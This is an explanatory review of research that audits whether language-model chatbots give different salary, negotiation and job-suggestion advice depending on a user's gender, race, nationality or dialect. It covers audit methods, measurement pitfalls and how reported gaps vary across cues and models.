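# Language Model Job and Salary Advice That Differs by Demographic Group, and Its Possible Effects on Workers' Expectations

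## The question and the background it needs

Many people now get career advice from chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which suggest jobs, courses of study and salaries to ask for. Researchers have found that this advice can change with the user's gender, race, nationality or caste even when the user's qualifications stay the same. It is harder to determine whether these differences affect people's working lives. A person given a lower salary figure might come to expect less, ask for less, or decide that a further degree isn't worth its cost, but might also ignore the chatbot and look at a pay survey.

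Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, ran nearly the simplest version of the experiment. In their prompt, someone applying for a job, such as senior specialist in medicine in Denver, Colorado, asks what base salary to request as an opening offer. One version begins "I am a female" and the other "I am a male". The two are otherwise identical, including an instruction to reply with only a dollar figure. In a number of these comparisons, the models' suggested salary was substantially lower for the woman.

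A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in one word, the demographic cue. An audit study sends many matched pairs to a model and compares the answers. When the answers are salaries, the recommended-pay gap is the difference between the salaries recommended for the two groups.

### How a model arrives at a salary figure

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to everything else. The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a figure like $95,000 usually takes several.)

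The model generates a salary recommendation in the same loop. After the dollar sign it produces digits, and the probability of each digit depends on all the text so far, including the word "female" if it is there. The model can do this without consulting a pay survey or using a formula for what a specialist in Denver earns. Some products add a web search, but the audit prompts described here are requests for just a number.

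The model learns the probabilities during training, by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained on many sentences in which "he" follows "the professor said that", which leads it to associate professors with men. Text that mentions women alongside lower salaries could have a similar effect. Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes how it answers users and can weaken such associations or add new ones.

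The same question asked twice may well produce a different number, because the software draws each word at random from the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the provider's servers. The servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different total, which can change which word is most likely when two are almost tied.

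We therefore learn very little from comparing one reply to a woman with one reply to a man. Each prompt has a distribution of possible answers, and an audit has to compare those distributions. Sorokovikova and colleagues ran every version of their salary prompt 30 times per model at a temperature of 0.6. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, submitted each of their 7,600 prompts 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT.

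Salary advice also has no correct answer to check it against, as Geiger and colleagues point out. An opening offer depends partly on what the job pays and partly on how hard the person wants to push. A demographic cue can therefore probably affect salary advice more than it can affect the answer to a factual question. Sorokovikova and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they assigned models a gender, ethnicity or migrant status and gave them multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons, while more than a quarter of the salary comparisons showed a significant difference in the advice. The two results are hard to compare directly because the exam prompts attached the identity to the model and the salary prompts attached it to the user.

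### How the user's gender or origin reaches the model

Few people state their sex when they ask about pay, but they may reveal it in other ways. Auditors have tested several cues. Geiger and colleagues had the user state pronouns. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, used an explicit statement in one experiment and a first name with matching pronouns in the other. Voice is also a cue, at least for models that take speech as input. *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, a 2026 paper on speech models, finds that answers adapt to a speaker's gender, far more reliably for female speakers than for male ones.

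Ordinary conversation reveals a good deal about a user even without names or pronouns. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for a model inferring a user's background from subtle cues in the prompt and adapting its answer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes shape those inferences.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the largest test on real conversations in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed the messages in which people identified themselves, and used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess each person's gender and country from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the guesses scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. Most of that signal was present in the first 5% of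 a history.

The model's errors may matter more here than its accuracy. It misidentified half of the women as men, and its written explanations show that it did so because it treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was male. It also placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. So a woman who mostly asks a chatbot about programming might get the advice the model would give a man. Audits that state the user's gender can't detect this. But Zaman and Garimella asked the model directly for a guess, and a model that can guess a user's gender when asked doesn't necessarily use that guess when it recommends a salary.

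Stored memory can carry cues from one conversation into later ones. In one common design, the product keeps notes about a user and inserts them into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Tailored to you* (2026) personalised a model in this way, using summaries of earlier conversations or a profile from a survey. The model receives a remembered fact as more text before the question, so the fact can shift the probabilities as a typed sentence would. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that memory makes their artificial prompts more realistic than they look. Hardly anyone would mention their sex, ethnicity and migrant status in a single question about pay, but an assistant may already have stored all three over months of conversations.

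### Adviser to the worker, adviser to the employer, screener

A language model can advise a worker on what pay to ask for, advise an employer on what to offer, or screen applications and recommend whom to interview. Audits of these three roles often appear together as evidence on "AI bias in hiring", but they can produce opposite results.

Geiger and colleagues asked ChatGPT what the opening salary offer should be for a fictional recent graduate about to join Google as a program manager. They asked both as the graduate and as the hiring manager. The median answer was higher when the graduate asked, by $7,500 in the oldest version of ChatGPT and by $25,000 in GPT-4 Turbo. As Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, a negotiation adviser arguably should favor whoever is asking. But the effect of gender also depended on who asked. GPT-4 Turbo gave significantly different figures for "he" and "she"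 when the graduate asked, but not when the hiring manager did.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a callback, meaning a move to the next stage of hiring. Three of the models in their gender comparison also appear in the negotiation study by Born and colleagues. As screeners, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women alike, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured women. As advisers to the worker, all three recommended higher salaries to men. The two studies also used different kinds of jobs (entry-level postings in one, professional positions in the other), so the model's role may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a model that treats male and female applicants alike in a screening audit can give them different advice.

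Advice also comes earlier than screening, before any employer has made a decision and sometimes before the worker has chosen a field or applied for a job. If a woman asks for $5,000 less because a chatbot suggested it and the employer agrees, the employer's records show that she got what she asked for.

A job seeker also can't easily discover whether her demographic group affected the advice she received. Born and colleagues stress that an employer usually holds the data to compare what it offers men and women, while a candidate never sees the advice that an otherwise identical person received. Each recommendation is also plausible on its own. She could ask again with only the word identifying her group changed, but the answers vary so much at random that a single rerun might show a gap where none exists or hide a real one.

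### The résumé experiments behind the method

Economists developed the matched-pair method to study human employers long before language models existed. Employers know more about applicants than researchers do, so if two groups with similar schooling and experience fare differently in survey data, the cause might be discrimination or something the employer saw that the survey didn't record. Some researchers responded by sending trained actors to interviews in pairs, one from each group. But no two actors were alike in everything except race, the actors knew what the study was about, and the method was expensive.

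For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan used fictitious résumés instead of actors. They sent 4,870 résumés with randomly assigned names in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that members of the public in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. Résumés with distinctively White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, or about one in ten, compared with 6.45%, or about one in fifteen, for those with distinctively African-American names.

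They also varied résumé quality. A better résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%. For African-American names, the rate went from 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This could affect whether people invest in skills, since a credential is a worse investment when employers reward it less.

In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger version, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

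They found that, on average, men and women were equally likely to hear back. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out. In an audit of language models, an average gender difference of zero across several models could likewise hide differences in opposite directions between individual models.

Language models make this kind of experiment fast and cheap. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job ads that appeared over most of a year, while Geiger and colleagues ran 395,200 queries in about a day for $107.60. Researchers can also ask a model for a salary figure, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, a crude measure that they regretted being unable to convert into gaps in hiring or earnings.

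The employers in the résumé experiments were making real decisions about people they believed to be real, and a missing callback was itself a small part of the harm. In an audit of chatbot salary advice, however, nobody receives the advice, so any harm depends on what a real user would have done with it.

### From cue to outcome

For advice to affect someone's pay or career, several things have to happen in order:

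cue → advice → expectation → choice → outcome

The model picks up a cue and gives different advice as a result. The advice may be a salary, an occupation, or a list of things to negotiate for. Born and colleagues found that models ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and company shares higher for men. The user then has to believe the advice enough to revise a wage expectation, which is what the person thinks they would earn in a given job or after a given education. The new expectation has to change a choice. It might lower the salary ask (the pay the candidate requests) or the reservation wage (the lowest pay the candidate would accept). It might also change the perceived return to education (the extra pay a person believes a qualification would bring), and so affect what they decide to study or how hard they decide to work. Finally, the choice has to affect what the person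 ends up earning or doing.

Audits measure the link from demographic cue to advice well because the auditor controls every word of the prompt, but they measure nothing after the model's reply. Born and colleagues state that they did not study how users respond, and that any later effect depends on users adopting the advice. They cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation influence how they bargain, but that research is about expectations in general. Support for the later links comes mainly from economic theory and from experiments that gave people information about pay from other sources.

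A hypothetical example shows how much a worker's loss depends on those links. Suppose a model recommends $5,000 less to a woman than to an identical man. If she lowers her expectation by half of that difference, her salary request by half of the change in her expectation, and the employer lowers its final offer by half of the change in her request, she loses $625 a year. If she ignores the model, she loses nothing. If she asks for exactly what it recommends and the employer agrees, she loses the full $5,000 a year, and later percentage raises would widen the gap. The audits measure the difference in recommendations but not the three fractions needed to calculate the loss.

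## How an audit measures a gap, and how the choice of cue changes the answer

The size of the gap that an audit reports depends on how the auditor signals group membership and averages the answers. These choices can make the same model seem to favour one group, the other or neither.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor starts with a base profile, which describes the job and the applicant without demographic information. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used profiles such as a software engineer with a computer science degree and three years of freelance work, who has an offer from a large company in Seattle and asks what starting salary to request. The profile should contain everything that could legitimately affect pay. If it omits experience, the model may in effect fill in a typical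 amount, which might differ between men and women. An audit also needs more than one profile, because a model could treat nurses and engineers differently. Tonneau and colleagues drew 5,000 salary prompts from combinations of 100 job profiles and 66 cities.

The auditor then adds the cue and changes nothing else. Tonneau and colleagues wrote some cues as a line of stored memory above the question, such as "User name is Tyrone".

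Next, the auditor either asks each question many times or sets the temperature to zero and asks once. Using temperature zero requires fewer queries, though some randomness remains.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a model gives a man a 51% chance of hearing $95,000 and a 49% chance of hearing $90,000, and gives a woman the reverse. Her average recommendation is only $100 lower. At temperature zero, however, each of them gets the likelier figure, so the audit records a gap of $5,000. (The opposite can happen too. If $95,000 is the likelier answer for both, the audit records no gap, however much the probabilities differ.)

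A program has to extract the figure from each reply, so most prompts tell the model to reply with only a single number. Auditors usually drop replies that contain no usable number. This is harmless if such replies are rare, but it could distort the result if a model refused to answer more often for one group.

The auditor then compares answers within matched pairs, subtracting one group's salary figure from the other's for the same profile. Surgeons earn far more than receptionists, and pairing keeps that variation from obscuring a gap of a few thousand dollars between groups.

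Finally, the auditor has to correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five in every hundred comparisons will look significant even if the model treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an auditor running twelve tests requires a p-value below about 0.004 instead of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports. Correcting can change an audit's conclusion. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups in hiring, lending and medical triage, none of which was significant after correction.

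### Ways to state the gap

Sa and Sb are the salaries that a model recommends to groups a and b for the same profile. The signed gap is the average of Sa − Sb. The ratio is the average for one group divided by the average for the other, so a female/male ratio of 0.98 means that the average recommendation for women is 2% lower. Both measures show which group gets the higher average recommendation, but differences in opposite directions cancel out. A model that recommends $5,000 more to male nurses than to female nurses, and $5,000 less to male engineers than to female engineers, could have a signed gap of zero.

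The share of significant pairs avoids that problem. The auditor tests each question separately and counts how many show a significant difference in either direction. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) calls this share "sensitivity" and reserves "bias" for a consistent signed difference across all the questions. Sorokovikova and colleagues also report a share of this kind, finding that more than a quarter of salary comparisons differed significantly. This measure shows how often the cue mattered, but not the size of the difference.

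Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, an audit of economic advice in India, used the relative pair gap:

|Sa − Sb| / ((Sa + Sb) / 2)

The relative gap between salary recommendations of $95,000 and $105,000 is their $10,000 difference divided by their $100,000 average, or 10%. Using a percentage allows comparison across jobs and currencies. Nair and colleagues average the relative gap over all pairs of recommendations and also report the share of pairs with a gap above 10%.

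These measures can give very different impressions of the same answers, for two reasons.

A tiny gap becomes statistically significant if the auditor asks often enough. Suppose a model's recommendations have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the true gap between two groups is $100. With 100 answers per group, the standard error (roughly, how far chance typically moves the estimate from the truth) is about $1,400, so the auditor couldn't reliably detect the gap. With 77,000 answers per group, the standard error falls to about $51, and the same $100 gap is just significant at the 5% level. Quadrupling the number of queries halves the standard error. Born and colleagues got a standard error of $159 from 6,000 queries. Their gap of $2,408 was about fifteen times that, but a gap of $320 would also have been significant. Significance therefore shows only that a gap probably isn't zero. More queries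 also can't make up for a narrow choice of jobs, since rerunning the same ten profiles a million times makes the estimate more precise only for those ten.

The second is that absolute measures count noise as bias. Imagine a model that ignores group membership entirely and recommends either 90 or 110 (in thousands of dollars, say) on the toss of a coin. A matched pair then has four equally likely outcomes:

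| Group a | Group b | Signed gap | Relative pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 | 110 | −20 | 20% |
| 110 | 90 | +20 | 20% |
| 110 | 110 | 0 | 0% |
| **Average** | | **0** | **10%** |

The model is fair on average, and the signed gap correctly averages zero. But the relative pair gap averages 10%, and half of all pairs exceed the 10% threshold. Asking each question more often reduces this false gap if the auditor averages each group's answers to the question before taking the absolute difference. It doesn't help if the auditor computes a gap for each pair of answers and then averages the gaps.

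Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, use Jensen's inequality to show that sampling noise inflates the average measured gap between groups, because the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They studied differences in model accuracy, but the same algebra applies to salaries. The inflation grows when an audit covers more groups and reports the distance between the highest and the lowest. If a coin toss sets each group's result at 90 or 110, that distance averages 10 for two groups and almost 19 for five, because five tosses nearly always include both values. Lum and colleagues also show that the expected variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which an auditor can estimate and subtract. When they did so on a real dataset, differences that had looked significant no longer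 were.

The main result of Nair and colleagues, an average difference of 20.2% between otherwise identical prompts, doesn't mean that one group got 20.2% less than another. They ran their models at temperature zero, which should remove much of the random variation in the answers. To check whether the differences had a consistent direction, they ranked the groups on each profile and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The two models with the largest gaps had the least consistent rankings.

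### What else would have changed the answer?

Even at temperature zero, a model can change its answer just because the wording changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. Without that comparison, the result of the gender swap would have looked like a serious bias.

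They then retested an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each change with a paraphrase that altered about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those involved gender. Rerunning the same prompt would not have been a sufficient comparison. Of 24 effects they checked against reruns, 14 exceeded the random variation, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the paraphrases. A paraphrase may slightly alter the meaning of a medical case, which would make the baseline too demanding. A null result here means that the auditor couldn't distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of rewording, so a small gender effect could still exist.

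Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors* why counting changed answers is a weak test. They call the rate at which a model changes its decision when the same prompt is repeated the instability floor, and it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. If a demographic cue changes the probability of a "yes", the expected rate of disagreement between the two groups' answers is the average of their floors plus only the square of that change. Suppose a cue raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Two answers to the original prompt would disagree 50% of the time, and so would an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the prompt with the cue, so the ten-point effect would not raise the count. A signed comparison, which takes the direction of the changes into account, would detect the effect with enough cases.

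Signed measures do find real effects. Yang and colleagues gave a model biographies of professors and nurses and swapped the gender. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, clearly more than paraphrasing did, though the model's final answer rarely changed.

These baselines come from medicine, and some recent medical audits include them in their design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group, so that the effect of a single name isn't mistaken for a group effect. It also uses the same random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) for both halves of each pair, and reports the noise floor and the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

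### The same group, signalled four ways

Most audits signal a user's group with one kind of cue, often names, and treat the result as the model's behaviour toward that group. Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice in the United States. They compared Black with White users and women with men, on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B.

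The audit used four kinds of cue. The first was a name, chosen from the 50 most distinctive for each combination of race and gender in three published lists. The second was dialect, for which a model translated the prompts into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had" became "I done had", and a native speaker checked every translated phrase. The third was a real earlier chat by an American of known race and gender, placed before the question. The fourth was an explicit statement, such as "User is a Black male".

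For each prompt, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one, which gave a list of shifts for each cue and group. They then calculated the correlations between the lists. Under the same cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. For the same group under different kinds of cue, the correlation was about 0.66. Adding a name therefore shifted the answers differently from other cues, but in nearly the same way whichever race the name suggested. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with a correlation of about 0.49.

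A correlation of 0.98 doesn't prove that the two groups got the same advice. If a model recommended exactly $5,000 less to every Black user, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. The ratios are what settle the size of the gap. For salary advice, they covered these ranges across the cues:

| Model | Female/male | Black/White |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.007 | 0.999 to 1.018 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.976 to 1.007 | 0.994 to 1.015 |
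| OLMo-2 7B | 0.976 to 1.004 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

Every range includes 1, so for every model, women or Black users appear to get less with at least one cue and more with another. Tonneau and colleagues counted a reversal only if two cues fell on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. All three models showed reversals in salary advice, for both race and gender. Across the three advice topics, reversals occurred in 8 of 9 combinations of model and topic for race, and in 8 of 9 for gender.

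How much a reversal matters depends on the model. On a $90,000 salary, GPT-5.2's gap ranges from $90 less for women to $630 more, and from $90 less for Black users to about $1,600 more. With this many prompts, a difference of $90 can be statistically reliable. Two auditors who report only the direction might therefore disagree about whether GPT-5.2 penalises or favours women, even though it gives men and women nearly the same figure.

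For OLMo-2, by contrast, the lowest Black/White ratio, 0.920, came from dialect. On a $90,000 salary, that is $7,200 less for someone who writes the same question in African American Vernacular English. An audit based on names would probably have missed this gap, because names tended to give ratios close to 1.

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how often an auditor using a single cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues. The estimate was 32.4% for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect did so in 6 of 9 combinations and conversation history in 5. However, three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names with almost identical effects. This tilts the majority toward names, so their agreement with it doesn't show that they are a safer choice.

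Random variation can't explain differences this large. In a subsample run five times, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue, and the standard deviation of each cue's average across runs was at most $676.

Different cues give different results partly because models recognise some much more readily than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, 10% from dialect, and almost never from an earlier conversation. The guess also predicted the model's salary advice better than the cue did. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, after adjustment for the cued race and the prompt's reading level.

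The cues also change the prompt in other ways. Conversation history made the prompts several times longer, and dialect changed the grammar of the request. OLMo-2 never identified a writer of African American Vernacular English as Black, yet it recommended lower salaries to these writers. It may have responded to the style without classifying the writer at all. That difference matters for fixing the model, but the user gets the lower figure either way.

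Other studies also find that the choice of cue matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models in writing and advice tasks. The cues produced more similar results overall, but the choice of cue could still change conclusions about bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested older models in the employer's role and found that pay gaps in LLaMA 7B and Mistral were about twice as large when pronouns signalled gender as when names did.

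### Cues in users' own writing

Kearney and colleagues wanted cues that occur naturally, so they took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a dataset that records each person's background. They tested Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B by placing each conversation before each test question, including questions about what starting salary to ask for, and recorded a single number at temperature zero.

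Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same stated qualifications. For women the result went the other way, though only in one model: Llama3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, while Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to non-binary users than to men. Older users got lower figures. The largest of the race and gender gaps was just over $400, or less than half a percent of a $90,000 salary. The share of questions with a significant difference was much more striking, and in some of the five subjects they tested, which also included medicine and law, it passed 50%. (Chance alone would produce about 5%.)

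The result for women conflicts with that of Born and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of Llama3 70B, recommended higher salaries to men. Born and colleagues used a stated gender or a name as the cue, whereas Kearney and colleagues used a real conversation written by a woman. The models and jobs also differed, so the cue may not fully explain the conflict, but Tonneau and colleagues found similar reversals within single models when the cue changed.

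Conversations with natural cues aren't strictly matched pairs, because a woman's conversation also differs from a man's in topic, length, tone and other ways. Kearney and colleagues adjusted statistically for age, ethnicity and type of conversation, but not for what people talked about. Some users may also have stated their identity outright. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so the gap between Black and White users could partly reflect region. Tonneau and colleagues used only Americans' conversations from the same dataset and found that differences between Black and White users were generally close to zero.

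Matched pairs isolate the effect of one signal, while real conversations can be used to estimate the advice users from each group would get, whatever the mixture of reasons. Real conversations are more relevant to effects on workers, though matched pairs are better evidence of why a gap exists.

### Judging two people side by side

Almost all salary audits put one person in each prompt. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this hides some of the bias. The study used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and one in standard American English, and had three models rate each tweet for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the AAVE tweets worse even when each prompt contained only one tweet, and the difference generally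 grew when both versions appeared together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) rose by 52%. The increase was less consistent in other versions of LLaMA, and results from rating tweets may not apply to salary advice.

Vohra and Ravikiran looked for a similar effect with names and didn't find it. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, which rated applicants one at a time or ranked four together. In hiring, their data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study of charitable aid reported, but in lending and triage their test wasn't sensitive enough to rule one out. Being first on the list helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured. When the applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked about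 the purpose of the request, they usually identified it as a test of fairness.

The two results may not conflict, because dialect carries more information than a name and Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Either way, the format matters more for an employer ranking applicants than for a worker asking about her own pay, who normally describes only herself.

### Limits of the method

Asking for a single number makes answers easy to compare but removes most of what a user would see. An ordinary reply might give a range, explain it, and suggest checking a pay survey. A model could recommend the same figure to two people but advise only one of them to push harder, and a one-number audit would record no difference. Tonneau and colleagues, Nair and colleagues, and Vohra and Ravikiran also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. When Vohra and Ravikiran did a small rerun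 with reasoning on, an already slight advantage for Black applicants shrank toward zero. Auditors also usually query a model directly through a programming interface, without the instructions and filters a company adds to its chat app.

Names are a convenient cue, but they suggest social class and age as well as race and gender. In the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used, the Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Minnie in one list and Jamiya, Kaniya and Taniyah in another, and the two sets suggest different generations. The White men's names include Binyomin, Stavros and Bjorn, which could suggest a religion or a foreign background. Using many names averages out the oddities of individual names, but it doesn't remove a connotation that most names for a group share.

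Models also change faster than researchers can audit them. Tonneau and colleagues tested a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. By May 2026, Nair and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4, and in September Vohra and Ravikiran published results for GPT-5.6. Published gaps were therefore often measured on models that many people have stopped using, and the gap in newer models may be smaller, larger or reversed. The Tonneau and Nair teams have both released their prompts and code, so anyone can repeat their measurements on a newer model.

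## Audits of which jobs and studies a model suggests

In a salary audit, the auditor specifies a job and asks the model what it should pay. But many people who ask a chatbot for career advice haven't settled on a job, and a model can then treat two groups differently by suggesting different work. The answers are lists of job titles rather than salaries, so an auditor has to sort the titles into types of work before comparing how often each group gets each type.

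### The laid-off friend

*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023) is an early audit whose prompts later researchers have reused. In each prompt, a user writes, "My friend just got laid off and is looking for work", adds that the friend will have to go back to a certain country without a new job, and asks what jobs to look into while the friend is still in the United States. The pronoun signals the friend's gender, and the country signals nationality. The audit covered 19 countries, a baseline that named no country, and three wordings of the question. Salinas and colleagues ran each combination 50 times on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, and on Meta's first LLaMA, for 6,000 replies per model. Both models date from early 2023, so the results describe how early chatbots behaved.

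ChatGPT and LLaMA both suggested assistant, associate and administrative jobs more often for women, and trades such as electrician, plumber and welder more often for men. ChatGPT's gender gaps were larger. In two of the three wordings, it was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse, labouring or delivery work for a man, while no gap in LLaMA's suggestions reached 10 points.

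Nationality made a much bigger difference, but mostly for one country. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT suggested software engineering and quality assurance jobs in over 90% of replies for every other nationality. For Mexicans the figure was below 15% in all three. The prompts also asked for each job's average pay, and ChatGPT's median was about $30,000 for Mexican men and $29,000 for Mexican women, against $85,000 to $106,000 for the other 18 countries. LLaMA also gave Mexicans the lowest median, but its gap was much smaller. (These are the models' own pay estimates, not official wages.)

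For the baseline friend, whose nationality was unstated, ChatGPT's median pay was only $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, though one would expect it to fall somewhere in the middle. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to wording, since removing the country also removed everything about going home. The missing details may also have changed what kind of worker the prompt implied. A foreigner who has to leave the United States after losing a job sounds like someone on a work visa, and many work visas go to skilled workers. ChatGPT may therefore have suggested jobs suited to an engineer for the friend from Portugal and jobs suited to an ordinary laid-off worker for the baseline friend. That wouldn't justify the result for Mexicans, because the Mexican and Portuguese prompts differ only in the name of the country.

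The prompts did not mention the friend's skills, so the models had to infer them. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating a person according to the real or supposed average of their group, and ChatGPT's inferences about Mexicans fit that description. A prompt that mentioned a degree and ten years of experience might well have produced a smaller gap.

### The same question on newer models

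Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, translated the laid-off-friend prompts into Spanish and German, added non-binary pronouns, and varied the friend's current country as well as the country of origin. They sent 300,000 prompts to five small models from the Llama family and sorted the suggested jobs into 22 official US categories.

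Llama3-8B-Instruct, which was post-trained to follow instructions, was by far the most even model. It kept a constant ratio of genders across all the job categories, and no country dominated any of them. The version without this post-training often tied pronouns to stereotyped jobs. Similarly, Latxa, a Llama 2 model further trained on Basque text, tended to suggest project management and computing jobs for Canadians with masculine pronouns and caregiving or cleaning jobs for those with feminine ones. Some models looked fairly balanced on gender alone or country alone but still gave low-status jobs to women from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco.

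Part of the raw model's unevenness could be noise. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues measured bias as distance from a perfectly even distribution. Noise increases that distance, especially in small samples, and the raw model produced about a tenth as many job suggestions as the instruction-tuned version, or fewer. But chance alone can't easily explain the stereotyped content of the suggestions.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, used more realistic questions, taken from posts about jobs, education, money and health on forums such as Reddit and Quora. They added the asker's gender and compared how much information men and women received. They found no significant overall difference in any of the four subjects. On most individual questions, however, one gender got a noticeably better reply, and these differences tended to cancel out across questions.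 The differences could matter to a user who asks only one question, but random variation between replies could produce the same pattern, so the study doesn't establish that gender caused them.

Few audits have asked the models in use in 2026 to suggest jobs. One of the closest is *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which examined career essays that a language model wrote about male and female subjects. With a neutral prompt, the model gave both genders stereotypically male occupations equally often. A matched-pair audit would find no gap in these results, although one could object that steering both genders toward male-typed work isn't neutral either. With a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5% of the essays about women assigned a stereotypically female job and none assigned a stereotypically male one. So a model that treats the genders alike by default can still stereotype heavily under different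 instructions. This matters for careers products because the companies that build them on a model write their own instructions.

### Matching a person to a job

Two well-known studies reverse the question by starting with an occupation and examining who fits it, which is closer to an employer's problem than a job seeker's.

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, used 320 first names that strongly signal race and gender. They told GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 70B to act as a hiring manager and pick one name from a list for each of 40 occupations. The prompt said the candidates had similar education and experience. When the list had eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders, GPT-3.5 picked White women's names most often in 28 occupations and Llama 3 did in 26. Hispanic names were never GPT-3.5's most frequent pick for any occupation. Black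 names were picked most often for rapper, and also for singer and social worker when Llama 3 chose from lists restricted to one gender.

An even split would give each of the eight groups 12.5% of the choices, so a group can be chosen more often than any other and still be chosen less than half the time. Although the models favored women when choosing, they generally recommended slightly lower salaries for women's names.

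The format of the task seems to matter a lot. In the yes-or-no screening audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of thirteen models that favoured men, and the only one that favoured White applicants. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by up to 5.8 percentage points. The preference for White names that Nghiem and colleagues found may therefore occur mostly in older models, while a preference for women in hiring tasks is common in later ones.

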